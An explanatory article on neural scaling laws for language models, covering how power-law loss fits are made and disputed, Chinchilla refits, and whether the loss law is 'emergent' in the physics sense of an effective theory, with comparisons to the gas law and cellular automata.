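# Neural scaling laws as emergent macroscopic regularities

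## The gas-law comparison and two meanings of emergence

A neural scaling law is a fitted equation that relates a neural network's prediction error to its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used in training. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the error falls smoothly as these quantities grow, following a simple mathematical form called a power law. Physicists know many laws of this kind, in which a few large-scale quantities predict how a system with an enormous number of parts will behave, and some of them would call such a law emergent. In AI research, the word usually has a nearly opposite meaning. It refers to an ability that appears in large models but that nobody could predict from small ones. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), confusion about the word has hampered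 discussion among journalists, researchers and members of the US Congress.

### Loss, scale and power laws

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their web text averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. After "The cat sat on the", a good model assigns a high probability to "mat" and almost none to "therefore". During training, an algorithm adjusts the model in small steps so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

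If a model assigns probability *p* to the true next token, its surprise at that token is −ln *p*, measured in nats. The surprise is 0.69 nats for a probability of one half, 2.30 for one tenth, and zero for certainty. The loss, or cross-entropy, is the average surprise per token on text that the model did not see in training, so lower is better. A model that gave all 50,257 tokens equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. Aggregate loss is the average over a broad sample of text, rather than over French alone or sums alone. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. Part of the loss is irreducible because some text cannot be predicted with certainty, such as how a stranger will finish the sentence "My favourite colour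 is".

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. A straight line has two, a slope and an intercept. The models of Kaplan and colleagues had between 768 and 1.5 billion, and the largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, had 175 billion. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it at six operations per parameter per token, two for running the model forwards and four for calculating the adjustments. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

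In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For loss *L* and number of parameters *N*, the law is *L* ∝ *N*^(−α), where the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.076 for model size when neither data nor compute limited performance. Doubling the parameters then multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. A loss of 4.0 nats at one million parameters would fall to 3.4 at ten million, 2.8 at a hundred million and 2.4 at a billion. On ordinary axes, those points form a curve that flattens out. On log-log axes, where equal distances represent equal factors, they lie on a straight line with a slope of −0.076. Halving the loss by increasing size alone takes roughly nine thousand times as many parameters.

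### The ideal gas law and "more is different"

Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these relations might be read as analogues of the ideal gas law. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, each with its own position and velocity, yet its pressure depends only on the volume, the temperature and the amount of gas, according to the equation *PV* = *nRT*. Halving the volume at a constant temperature doubles the pressure, for helium just as for nitrogen. In the comparison, a network's individual parameters correspond to the molecules, while model size, data and compute correspond to volume and temperature.

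The analogy has an experimental basis. Kaplan and colleagues held the number of parameters fixed and changed the shape of the network, making it deeper and narrower or shallower and wider. The loss changed by only a few percent, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40. They also acknowledged a weakness in the analogy. The constant *R* is the same for every ideal gas, whereas the constants in their equations depend on how text is split into tokens, and they did not know which of their results would carry over from language to other kinds of data.

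Kaplan and colleagues also lacked a derivation of the scaling laws. They hoped for a "statistical mechanics" beneath the "thermodynamics" they had observed, since physicists had the gas law long before statistical mechanics explained it from the motion of molecules. Six years later, nobody has supplied a complete one. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list neural scaling laws beside the laws of Boyle, Kepler and Ohm as simple empirical laws of macroscopic quantities, but concede that nobody yet knows why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. They are encouraged that many physical laws began as empirical regularities and were explained later. This history gives some reason for optimism, but a list of textbook laws leaves out regularities that were never explained.

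*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) instead compares neural scaling laws with critical phenomena. Near the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, for example, several of its properties follow power laws, and physically different materials share the same exponents, which physicists call universality. The lecture notes describe the numerical universality of neural scaling laws as less striking, and treat the idea of an underlying thermodynamics as a tempting speculation.

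Two paragraphs after the gas law, Kaplan and colleagues warn that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements", and they add the phrase "more is different". They give the example of economic growth, where total output rises smoothly and the curve doesn't show which technologies are driving it. They suggest that a smoothly falling loss may similarly hide what look like qualitative changes in capability.

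In his 1972 essay "More is different", the physicist Philip Anderson opposed the idea that the behaviour of a whole can be worked out from the laws of its parts. As Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) summarise his view in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, large systems need their own laws at their own level. Writers who use "emergence" in either of its current meanings appeal to this essay.

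### Sudden abilities and effective laws

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularized the newer meaning. The paper has more than 5,500 citations, according to the review *Emergence* (2025). It defines an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Taken alone, that definition is too broad to be interesting. CSET points out that a professional basketball player has abilities the same person lacked at age five, and nobody finds this mysterious. Wei and colleagues add the more important point that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the ability. On a graph of test score against scale, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above it.

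One of their cases shows such an extrapolation going wrong. Word in Context is a downstream task, meaning that it tests what a model can do rather than how well it predicts text. The model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general type, with about eight times the compute of PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version. It scored above chance, so more scale was enough to improve on chance.

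However, an ability can emerge at a much smaller size in one family of models than in another. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion, performed near chance, while the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better with less training compute. They suspect that better data and differences in architecture explain the gap.

The older meaning comes from complexity science. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) illustrates it with a fluid. A molecular description tracks the position and momentum of every particle. Fluid dynamics predicts the flow from only a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and total mass. Replacing particle-level details with bulk quantities is called coarse-graining, and a law that predicts using only coarse-grained variables is an effective theory. Its variables screen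 off the microscopic details, meaning that once an engineer knows the bulk quantities, further facts about single molecules add nothing to the prediction.

Whether a detail is screened off depends on what is being predicted. At the same temperature and in the same volume, equal numbers of nitrogen and carbon monoxide molecules exert practically the same pressure, so predicting the pressure doesn't require knowing which gas it is. Predicting how the gas will affect someone who breathes it does, because carbon monoxide is poisonous.

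Emergence in this older sense does not require a jump, as Krakauer and colleagues say explicitly. They complain that the AI literature has almost entirely lost the idea of an effective theory, and they note that most of the roughly 100 papers surveyed by Berti and colleagues equate emergence with the abrupt appearance of an ability. Successful forecasting counts against emergence in the newer sense but is necessary for it in the older one. A claim that an ability emerged suddenly fails if extrapolation from smaller models would have predicted it, whereas a claim that an effective law has emerged fails if the law does not predict, or predicts well only when microscopic details are added back in.

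The loss law resembles an emergent law in the older sense because it makes predictions from very few variables while ignoring billions of parameters. Whether it qualifies depends on stricter criteria than these. Krakauer and colleagues do not conclude that it does. They would reserve the word "emergent" for cases in which a network performs a task using new coarse-grained internal representations. They treat smooth scaling as a baseline and would find a break in it more interesting.

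### Predictable averages and unpredictable abilities

The same series of models can have a loss that follows a scaling law and an ability that appears unexpectedly, because loss and ability are different quantities. Three-digit addition is the standard example. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) report that versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of such sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. If the scaling exponent from Kaplan and colleagues holds between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, the aggregate loss fell by about 18% over that range while accuracy rose tenfold.

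The example is less clear-cut than its fame suggests. Wei and colleagues say the ability appears at 13 billion parameters, but the summary of their work in Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* describes performance on multi-digit addition as flat from 100 million to 13 billion. The two accounts apparently differ on whether a score of 8% counts as the start of the ability. GPT-3 had no versions between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the data cannot show how steeply performance rose between those sizes. Researchers also dispute how much of such a jump comes from the way they score the answers.

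Ganguli and colleagues explain the coexistence by comparing it to weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than as a seasonal average because single data points vary far more than broad averages do. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can produce, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes smoothly. Suppose that the answers to sums account for one token in a million, and that a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of one in a thousand to near certainty. Its loss on those tokens drops by 6.9 nats, but its aggregate loss drops by only 0.0000069 nats. Doubling the parameters of a model with a loss of 2.4 nats lowers the loss by about 0.12 nats, more than ten thousand times as much, so the aggregate loss alone would not show that the model had learned to add.

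A model's abilities can also surprise people without a sudden jump in performance. Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, a group that included five of the ten people who wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper, gave language models short descriptions of criminal defendants in Florida and asked whether each person would reoffend. They chose this task because they think no language model should do it. Accuracy rose with size, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk score. When the descriptions included race, that model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The team cautioned that the dataset has measurement errors and biases, which makes the figures poor evidence about real courtrooms, but they are still decent evidence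 that a model can have a harmful skill that nobody designed and that stays unknown until somebody tests for it.

Ganguli and colleagues drew a concern about policy from this mixture. Scaling laws make investing in large models much less risky. A company can estimate in advance what a training run will cost and what loss it will reach, and because lower loss goes with better performance *on average* across many tasks, it can expect a return without knowing which products will succeed. This predictability speeds up development, even though the unpredictable part makes it hard to anticipate what happens once the models are in use. I think the strongest part of the argument is that average performance is enough for an investor with many applications but not for somebody worried about one particular harm.

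The average is enough for an investor with many applications, but not for someone worried about one particular harm.

They therefore proposed publicly funded computing power so that academics could study large models, more red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour before release), and evaluation tools for finding unknown capabilities as well as measuring known ones. They also asked for a systematic study of abrupt jumps, including whether any leading indicators precede them. Their impression was that jumps occur in a minority of tasks but are not especially rare, though they called this evidence anecdotal.

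A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm, such as autonomous cyberattack or help with biological weapons. Because it is a specific ability, it can appear unexpectedly even when the average loss falls smoothly. CSET gives the example of models that suddenly become able to find and exploit critical software flaws at a certain scale, which would be harder to handle than a gradual, expected improvement. This leaves open whether a loss law that is emergent in the sense of an effective law helps anyone foresee a dangerous capability.

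## How the loss law is fitted and how far it holds

To fit a scaling law, researchers train a series of small models, called a scaling ladder, and measure each one's final loss on text held out from training. They then fit a curve to the results and extend it to a model much larger than any they have trained. OpenAI used this method to predict GPT-4's loss before its training was complete. A scaling ladder often supplies only a few dozen points, as Mlodozeniec and Frei point out in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026).

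Every run on the ladder also involves choices unrelated to scale. The learning rate sets how large a step the training algorithm takes in adjusting the parameters, and the batch size sets how much text it processes before each step. Researchers call such settings hyperparameters and find good values mostly by trial. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how much this search matters by fitting a law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and testing it on models with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law to fit, and 16 were still too few for a reliable estimate. With 64 combinations the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it became accurate.

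Small models are the most sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. So the power law describes the loss of a well-tuned model of each size, and a carelessly trained series of models may not show it. The gas law is different in this respect, because a gas in a sealed vessel settles at its pressure without tuning.

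### Three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues gave one equation for each quantity that can hold a model back:

*L*(*N*) = (*N*c / *N*)^0.076, with *N*c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³ parameters

*L*(*D*) = (*D*c / *D*)^0.095, with *D*c ≈ 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens

*L*(*C*) = (*C*c / *C*)^0.050, with *C*c ≈ 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days

The equation for parameters, *N*, applies to models trained almost to convergence on plenty of text. The one for data, *D*, applies to large models trained on limited text until the loss on held-out text stops falling. The one for compute, *C*, assumes the developer picks the best model size for the budget. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

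Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, so the equation gives a loss of 2.66 nats at one petaflop-day, 2.37 at ten and 2.11 at a hundred. Kaplan and colleagues checked the trend over eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in parameters, but only a little over two in data.

In the first equation, *N*c is the number of parameters at which the loss would be exactly one nat. Its value depends on the tokenizer, the rule that splits text into tokens, so it is not a natural constant. If a new tokenizer puts twice as much text into each token and the model's total loss over a page stays the same, the loss per token doubles at every model size. The exponent is still 0.076, but *N*c grows by a factor of 2^(1/0.076), or about nine thousand.

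These equations also let the loss fall towards zero as scale grows, which is impossible for text that is partly unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues knew this and estimated where their equations would contradict each other. Their recipe for using compute efficiently increases the data only slowly, so the loss given by *L*(*C*) eventually falls below what *L*(*D*) allows for that much data. They put this point at around 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters and 1.7 nats, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way, and expected the laws to fail there or earlier.

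### A law with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted an equation that combines size and data and includes the irreducible loss:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss of an ideal predictor, which should equal the entropy of natural text. *A*/*N*^α is the penalty for a finite number of parameters, and *B*/*D*^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. The sum of the two penalties is the reducible loss. Researchers find the five constants by minimizing the mismatch between the equation and the measured losses. This mismatch has many local minima, so a search can get stuck in a poor one. Researchers usually start the search from thousands of different points and keep the best result. Hoffmann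 and colleagues also used a measure of error that gives less weight to large misses, so that a few failed runs would not distort the curve.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and two colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI tried to repeat the fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a figure in the published paper by reading the position and colour of each dot, which gave them the losses to within about 0.01 nats. They fitted 240 runs and left out five outliers.

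Their constants differ considerably from the original ones. The table compares the two sets and shows the results of applying each to Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| | Original fit (2022) | Refit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
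| *B* | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.0852 | 0.0815 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.1423 | 0.0752 |
| Loss in nats | 1.921 | 1.974 |

*B* is five times larger in the refit, yet the two losses differ by only 0.053 nats, or less than 3%. For a model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data, the difference is 0.02 nats. The data constrain the curve much better than they constrain its constants. *B* and β can rise together with little effect on the curve over the range the runs cover, and a higher *E* can offset smaller penalties.

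Two mistakes account for the discrepancy. The original team rounded β to 0.28 in the published paper, which on its own inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical training set and raises the loss in the example from 1.921 to 1.942. Their search for the best constants also stopped too early, because they averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. One of the lead researchers on the original paper confirmed this. The same mistake produced implausibly narrow confidence intervals, which according to Besiroglu and colleagues would have required about 600,000 training runs.

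The constants are therefore poor candidates for physical quantities. Taken literally, *B* is the data penalty for a model trained on a single token. In the refit, this is 2,085 nats, although guessing uniformly among 50,257 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8. The value of *B* comes from extrapolating the fit more than nine orders of magnitude below the smallest training set. *E* has a clearer interpretation, but the two fits differ by 0.12 nats, about four times the standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues give for their estimate. Treating *E* as a measurement of the entropy of text therefore requires specifying the fit, the tokenizer and the collection of text.

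The two fits also disagree more the further they are extrapolated. For a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its data, the original constants give a loss of 1.806 nats. The refit puts the irreducible loss at 1.817, which would mean that no model of any size could get that low. At 20 tokens per parameter, reaching a loss of 1.90 takes about 1.9 times Chinchilla's compute by the original constants and about 36 times by the refit. The curve is so flat at this scale that a few hundredths of a nat correspond to a large difference in compute.

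Mlodozeniec and Frei show that correcting the mistakes of 2022 doesn't remove this problem. They fitted the equation in the standard way to four published ladders, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. They then searched for other sets of constants that matched the data at least as well, and kept those giving the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the ladder's largest compute. Depending on the ladder, the two extremes differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a target loss. Part of this spread came from the standard search, whose fitting error was 2% to 180% above the best possible value. However, on an artificial ladder, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75. A loss forecast for a model slightly larger than the ladder can be quite good, but an estimate of the compute needed to reach a loss far below the ladder's may be off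 by a factor of ten or more.

### Which details drop out

The comparison with a gas depends on the details of the network having little effect. In the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues, shape changed the loss by a few percent, which is not negligible, because with an exponent of 0.076, removing a third of the parameters would be expected to raise the loss by only 3%. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, use a more demanding measure, comparing the loss added by a poor shape with the reducible loss alone. In their fit to the Chinchilla models, the best ratio of width to depth is about 64, and any ratio between about 20 and 180 adds less than 5% to the reducible loss, or roughly 0.01 nats for a model like Chinchilla. They suggest that shape appears not to matter because developers already work near the optimum, where changing the shape barely affects the loss.

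The choice of text also has a mild effect. Kaplan and colleagues trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, then tested the models on books, Wikipedia and other web text. The loss was higher on these but fell with model size along a nearly parallel line. The type of network matters more. Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM design. The two did equally well on tokens early in a passage, but the LSTM did worse on later ones, where a good prediction draws on more of the preceding text.

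Whole training curves give stronger evidence that details don't matter. A training curve plots the loss against the amount of training, and large models have longer and lower curves than small ones. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, rescaled the curves for transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters. They measured training as a fraction of the full run, subtracted the estimated irreducible loss, and divided what remained by its value at the end of the run. The curves for the different sizes then fell onto a single curve. Physicists call this scaling collapse and look for it when they compare systems of different sizes, such as large and small samples of a magnet.

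The collapse follows from a short calculation. In units where *A* and *B* equal one, the loss is *L* = *E* + *N*^(−α) + *D*^(−β). Compute is proportional to *N* times *D*, so on a fixed budget a model 1% larger gets about 1% less data. At the best size, the benefit of extra parameters exactly offsets the harm from less data, so α*N*^(−α) = β*D*^(−β). The data term is therefore *r* = α/β times the parameter term for every model of the best size for its budget. After a fraction *x* of the training, the rescaled loss is (*rx*^(−β) + 1)/(*r* + 1). This doesn't depend on *N*, so these models follow the same curve whatever their size.

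This derivation implies that the curves must coincide if the loss is a sum of two power laws and each model gets the right amount of data, so the collapse partly restates the law that it seems to confirm. But when developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, as they usually do, the curves stop following a sum of power laws and still collapse, even more tightly. Over as much as the last half of training, the differences between sizes were smaller than the differences between runs of the same model with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its random starting values. Some of that precision comes from dividing each curve by its own final value, which removes noise that persists throughout the run. The experiments also cover only an eightfold range of model sizes, and the transformers predicted chess moves and small images cut into tokens, not ordinary prose.

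Qiu and colleagues also found two changes that break the collapse. They normally increased the data for the chess models in proportion to roughly the 1.02 power of model size. When they raised the exponent to 1.2, the curves separated. The curves also separated when they trained simpler networks with one learning rate for all widths instead of adjusting it, even at small sizes where the final losses were almost identical. As with the tuning experiments, model size alone determines the curve only if the learning rate and the amount of data are already set correctly for each size.

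### How to divide a compute budget

For two years, the best-known disagreement about scaling laws was over how to split extra compute between a larger model and more data. According to Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), the earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues (2020) was to use ten times as much compute on a model 5.5 times as large, with 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. The best model size grows with compute *C* as *C*^0.73 according to the 2020 paper and as roughly *C*^0.5 according to the 2022 one.

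Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways. Taking the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute gave 0.50. Training models of many sizes on each of nine fixed compute budgets, and finding the size with the lowest loss for each budget, gave 0.49. Fitting the equation with five constants gave 0.46. They then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters and about a quarter of the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. This showed that their advice was better, but did not explain why the two teams had reached different answers.

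Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one fixed schedule for all runs, so the runs they cut short never reached the small steps at the end of the schedule. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and found it mostly wrong. They first imitated the 2020 set-up on two collections of web text and got exponents of 0.84 and 0.86, close to the 0.88 Kaplan and colleagues had found before adjusting for batch size. They then changed one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs in all.

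Counting the operations in the network's last layer, which the 2020 paper had left out, lowered the exponent to about 0.70. The omission had excluded about 10% of the compute for the larger models but about 90% for the smallest, which changed the slope of the fitted line. The warmup, an initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually, had also lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the size of the model, so some small models were still warming up when they should have finished training. Shortening the warmup for small models lowered the exponent to 0.60. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed, only lowered it to 0.57. Porian and colleagues then tuned the batch size and other settings separately for each model size, went back to a constant learning rate, and got 0.50 on one collection of text and 0.52 on the other.

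A related explanation is that the two papers counted parameters differently. Language models contain embeddings, large tables that turn each token into a list of numbers, and Kaplan and colleagues excluded them because this made the trends cleaner. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes the disagreement mainly to this choice, combined with the small size of the models in the 2020 study. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found the same effect in tiny two-layer networks. When they counted the embeddings, the best model size and the best amount of data grew at nearly the same rate, as in the 2022 paper. Leaving the embeddings out of the count for the same training runs gave an exponent of 0.74 for model size, close to the 2020 figure.

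Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters and concluded that the choice makes little difference. The results are compatible, because Lourie and colleagues were asking whether each count yields a law that fits well, and each did. A law can fit well and still have the wrong exponent for dividing a compute budget between model size and data, because the loss is not very sensitive to that division. According to the equations of Kaplan and colleagues, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. This low sensitivity probably helped the mistaken advice survive for two years, since models built on it still improved with scale.

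The episode complicates the comparison with physics because the size of a network, unlike volume or temperature, has no agreed definition. It depends on which parameters are counted. This choice matters less as models grow, because embeddings make up a smaller share of the total, but the ladders used to fit the law consist of small models.

### Bends, breaks and errors of fit

A power law is a straight line on log-log axes if the loss falls toward zero, but it bends if the loss levels off at a higher floor. Barkeshli and colleagues complain that many researchers leave out the floor and fit a straight line anyway. They tested the effect of this on six models from Pythia, a public series trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the average squared error almost ten times larger.

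This explains why published exponents can look incompatible. According to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), the loss in the 2020 paper falls as *C*^(−0.057), with no floor and no adjustment for batch size, whereas in the Chinchilla law the loss above the floor falls as *C*^(−0.178). The larger exponent does not mean that total loss falls faster. By the refitted constants, ten times Chinchilla's compute would remove about a third of its loss above the floor but less than 3% of its total loss, while the equation without a floor predicts a 12% fall.

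Some bends may have other causes. A broken power law has one exponent up to a certain scale and a different one beyond it. Kaplan and colleagues saw a lump in their compute curve where the best model went from one layer to two, and they left one-layer models out of the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed slight curvature in their larger models and suggested that future work might allow for it. Porian and colleagues also saw some curvature, although a power law with a floor described their best losses fairly well. These findings don't establish a sharp break in the loss of large models. However, a gentle break is hard to distinguish from an approaching floor over a short range, and a series of models can't show a break that occurs beyond the largest one.

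Barkeshli and colleagues also object to the five-constant equation itself, which they say has no theoretical basis and fits poorly. Its root-mean-square error on the reconstructed Chinchilla data is about 0.022 nats. When they fitted a separate curve in *D* for each model size, this error fell to about 0.009 nats. They concede that this is unsurprising, since separate curves have many more adjustable constants. The separate curves also can't predict the loss for a model size that nobody has trained, and making such predictions is the main purpose of a scaling law.

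Their preferred replacement is a small neural network that learns the loss as a function of *N* and *D*. Its squared error on held-out runs was roughly half that of the equation. They chose those runs at random, so most lay among the runs used for the fit. Interpolation is easier than extrapolation, and a flexible method that interpolates well may extrapolate badly. The network and the equation implied nearly the same way to divide a budget, with exponents of 0.48 and 0.51 respectively.

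More seriously, β mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 in the separate fits, depending on the model size, whereas the equation assumes a single value. Some of the spread may be noise, because each fit uses only a small part of the 240 runs. In other experiments on ordinary text, the exponent for model size was about 0.35 with standard training and 0.5 with a different rule for adjusting the starting values and learning rates to the network's width. If further experiments confirm this, a detail of the training method changes the exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and the two sets of runs also differed in batch size and length of text.

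Liu and Gore argue nearly the opposite, that general features of the networks set the exponents for size and data at one third and only the coefficients depend on details. As part of their case, they note that the original and refitted values of β, 0.28 and 0.37, are both close to one third. Agreement that loose would also be consistent with many other theories.

Researchers also haven't settled on the form of the equation. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one that combines the exponents of the Chinchilla law with the way Kaplan and colleagues joined size and data. When the equations were fitted to only an L-shaped selection of runs from one published set, the new equation's error on the most distant test points was about a sixth of the Chinchilla equation's. When they were fitted to the full set, their errors were nearly equal.

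A typical error of 0.022 nats is small compared with a loss of about 2. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by 0.02 nats between random seeds, so no equation in *N* and *D* alone could do much better on single runs with that much noise. But by the refitted constants, doubling the compute of a model like Chinchilla lowers its loss by only 0.018 nats, so an error of this size can mask the effect of doubling compute.

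## Whether the loss law is emergent in the sense of complexity science

The loss law predicts a network's loss from very few variables without using its microscopic detail, but complexity scientists disagree about what else emergence requires. Some require that the future of the large-scale variables can be predicted efficiently from those variables. Others require the law to hold whatever the parts are made of, to be difficult or impossible to derive from them, or to reflect new structure inside the system.

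### From molecules to a gas law

The gas law makes a good standard because physicists can derive it from the motion of the molecules. Picture *M* molecules of mass *m* in a box of volume *V*. A molecule that hits a wall at speed *v*ₓ bounces straight back and gives the wall a push of 2*mv*ₓ. If the box has length ℓ, the molecule returns after a time of 2ℓ/*v*ₓ, so its average force on the wall is *mv*ₓ²/ℓ. Dividing by the area of the wall gives a pressure of *mv*ₓ²/*V*. The molecules move equally in all three directions, so *v*ₓ² is on average a third of the squared speed *v*², and the total pressure *P* satisfies

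*PV* = *M* × *m*⟨*v*²⟩/3

The angle brackets stand for an average over all the molecules. Temperature *T* measures their average kinetic energy, and *m*⟨*v*²⟩/3 equals *kT*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. This gives *PV* = *MkT*, which is the same law as *PV* = *nRT* but with molecules counted individually instead of in moles.

The calculation starts with six numbers for each molecule, three for its position and three for its velocity, and coarse-grains them into a single average. Once the temperature is known, the separate velocities add no information about the gas's macroscopic behavior. The molecules' mass also drops out, so helium and nitrogen obey the same law.

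Macroscopic variables never screen off microscopic detail perfectly. The pressure of a gas fluctuates as more or fewer molecules happen to hit the wall. For *M* molecules, the relative size of the fluctuations is roughly 1/√*M*, which is about 10% for a hundred molecules and one part in 10¹¹ for the 10²² molecules in a litre of air. A loss that varies by 0.02 nats between random seeds can therefore still be emergent, even though it depends slightly on microscopic detail.

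### Efficient prediction

An observer could describe a gas by many other averages, but some descriptions are useless. For example, if a single category includes every possible arrangement of molecules, predicting that the gas will be in it tomorrow is correct but uninformative. Shalizi and Moore's *What Is a Macrostate?* gives two conditions for a good set of large-scale variables.

The first is that their present values must predict their future values as well as their whole history would. Recording only the magnetic field around a piece of iron fails this test, because the iron's response also depends on earlier fields. Recording its magnetization as well makes the history unnecessary. Shalizi and Moore describe science as adding variables in this way until the set's present values are enough to predict its future values.

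The second condition is predictive efficiency, the share of the information in the present state that helps predict the future. It equals *E*/*C*, where *C* is the number of bits needed to specify the present state and *E* is the number of bits it provides about the future.

Shalizi and Moore work this out for a cubic centimetre of argon held at a fixed temperature and pressure, with a fixed number of atoms. Its internal energy still fluctuates, and specifying it takes 33.3 bits. Over a millisecond, 4.4 bits of new uncertainty appear, so 28.9 of the 33.3 bits remain useful, an efficiency of 0.87. Specifying all the atoms takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and half of those are useless after a nanosecond, so the efficiency is 0.5. The atoms are less efficient even though their prediction covers a period a million times shorter. Shalizi and Moore say that one set of variables emerges from another if it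 is a coarse-graining of the other and predicts itself more efficiently. Some coarse-grainings are less efficient than the original description, which their colleague J. P. Crutchfield calls "submergence".

The loss law compresses. Storing 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes about 10¹² bits, whereas about 21 bits are enough to give *N* and *D* to within 1% over a range of six orders of magnitude. But the definition applies to variables that change by themselves, whereas *N* stays the same throughout training and the developer chooses *D*. The loss does change during training but, as with the iron, its current value doesn't determine its later ones. Two runs of the same model can have the same loss at the same moment and different losses a day later, because one has already lowered its learning rate and the other has not. On this criterion the loss law is incomplete, because nobody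 has shown that its variables are enough to predict their own future values.

### Exact coarse-graining in cellular automata

In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld studied a much simpler system, the elementary cellular automaton, for which they could require exact answers. It is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns black or white to each of the eight possible colourings of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

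Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the automaton's row into blocks, replaced each block with a single coarse cell, and searched for a second rule that governs the coarse cells. A pair of rules passes only if running the original automaton and then coarse-graining the result always gives the same answer as coarse-graining the starting row and then running the second rule. Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld took blocks of three and made the coarse cell black only if all three cells were black. The coarse cells then follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if both of its neighbours are black, so the black regions shrink.

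They succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules and suspect that they failed with the other 16 only because they lacked computing power. The successes include rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can. No algorithm can answer every question about its long-term behaviour, yet some of its coarse-grained behaviour is easy to predict. Rule 110 therefore shows that a system can be irreducible in detail and still predictable at large scale.

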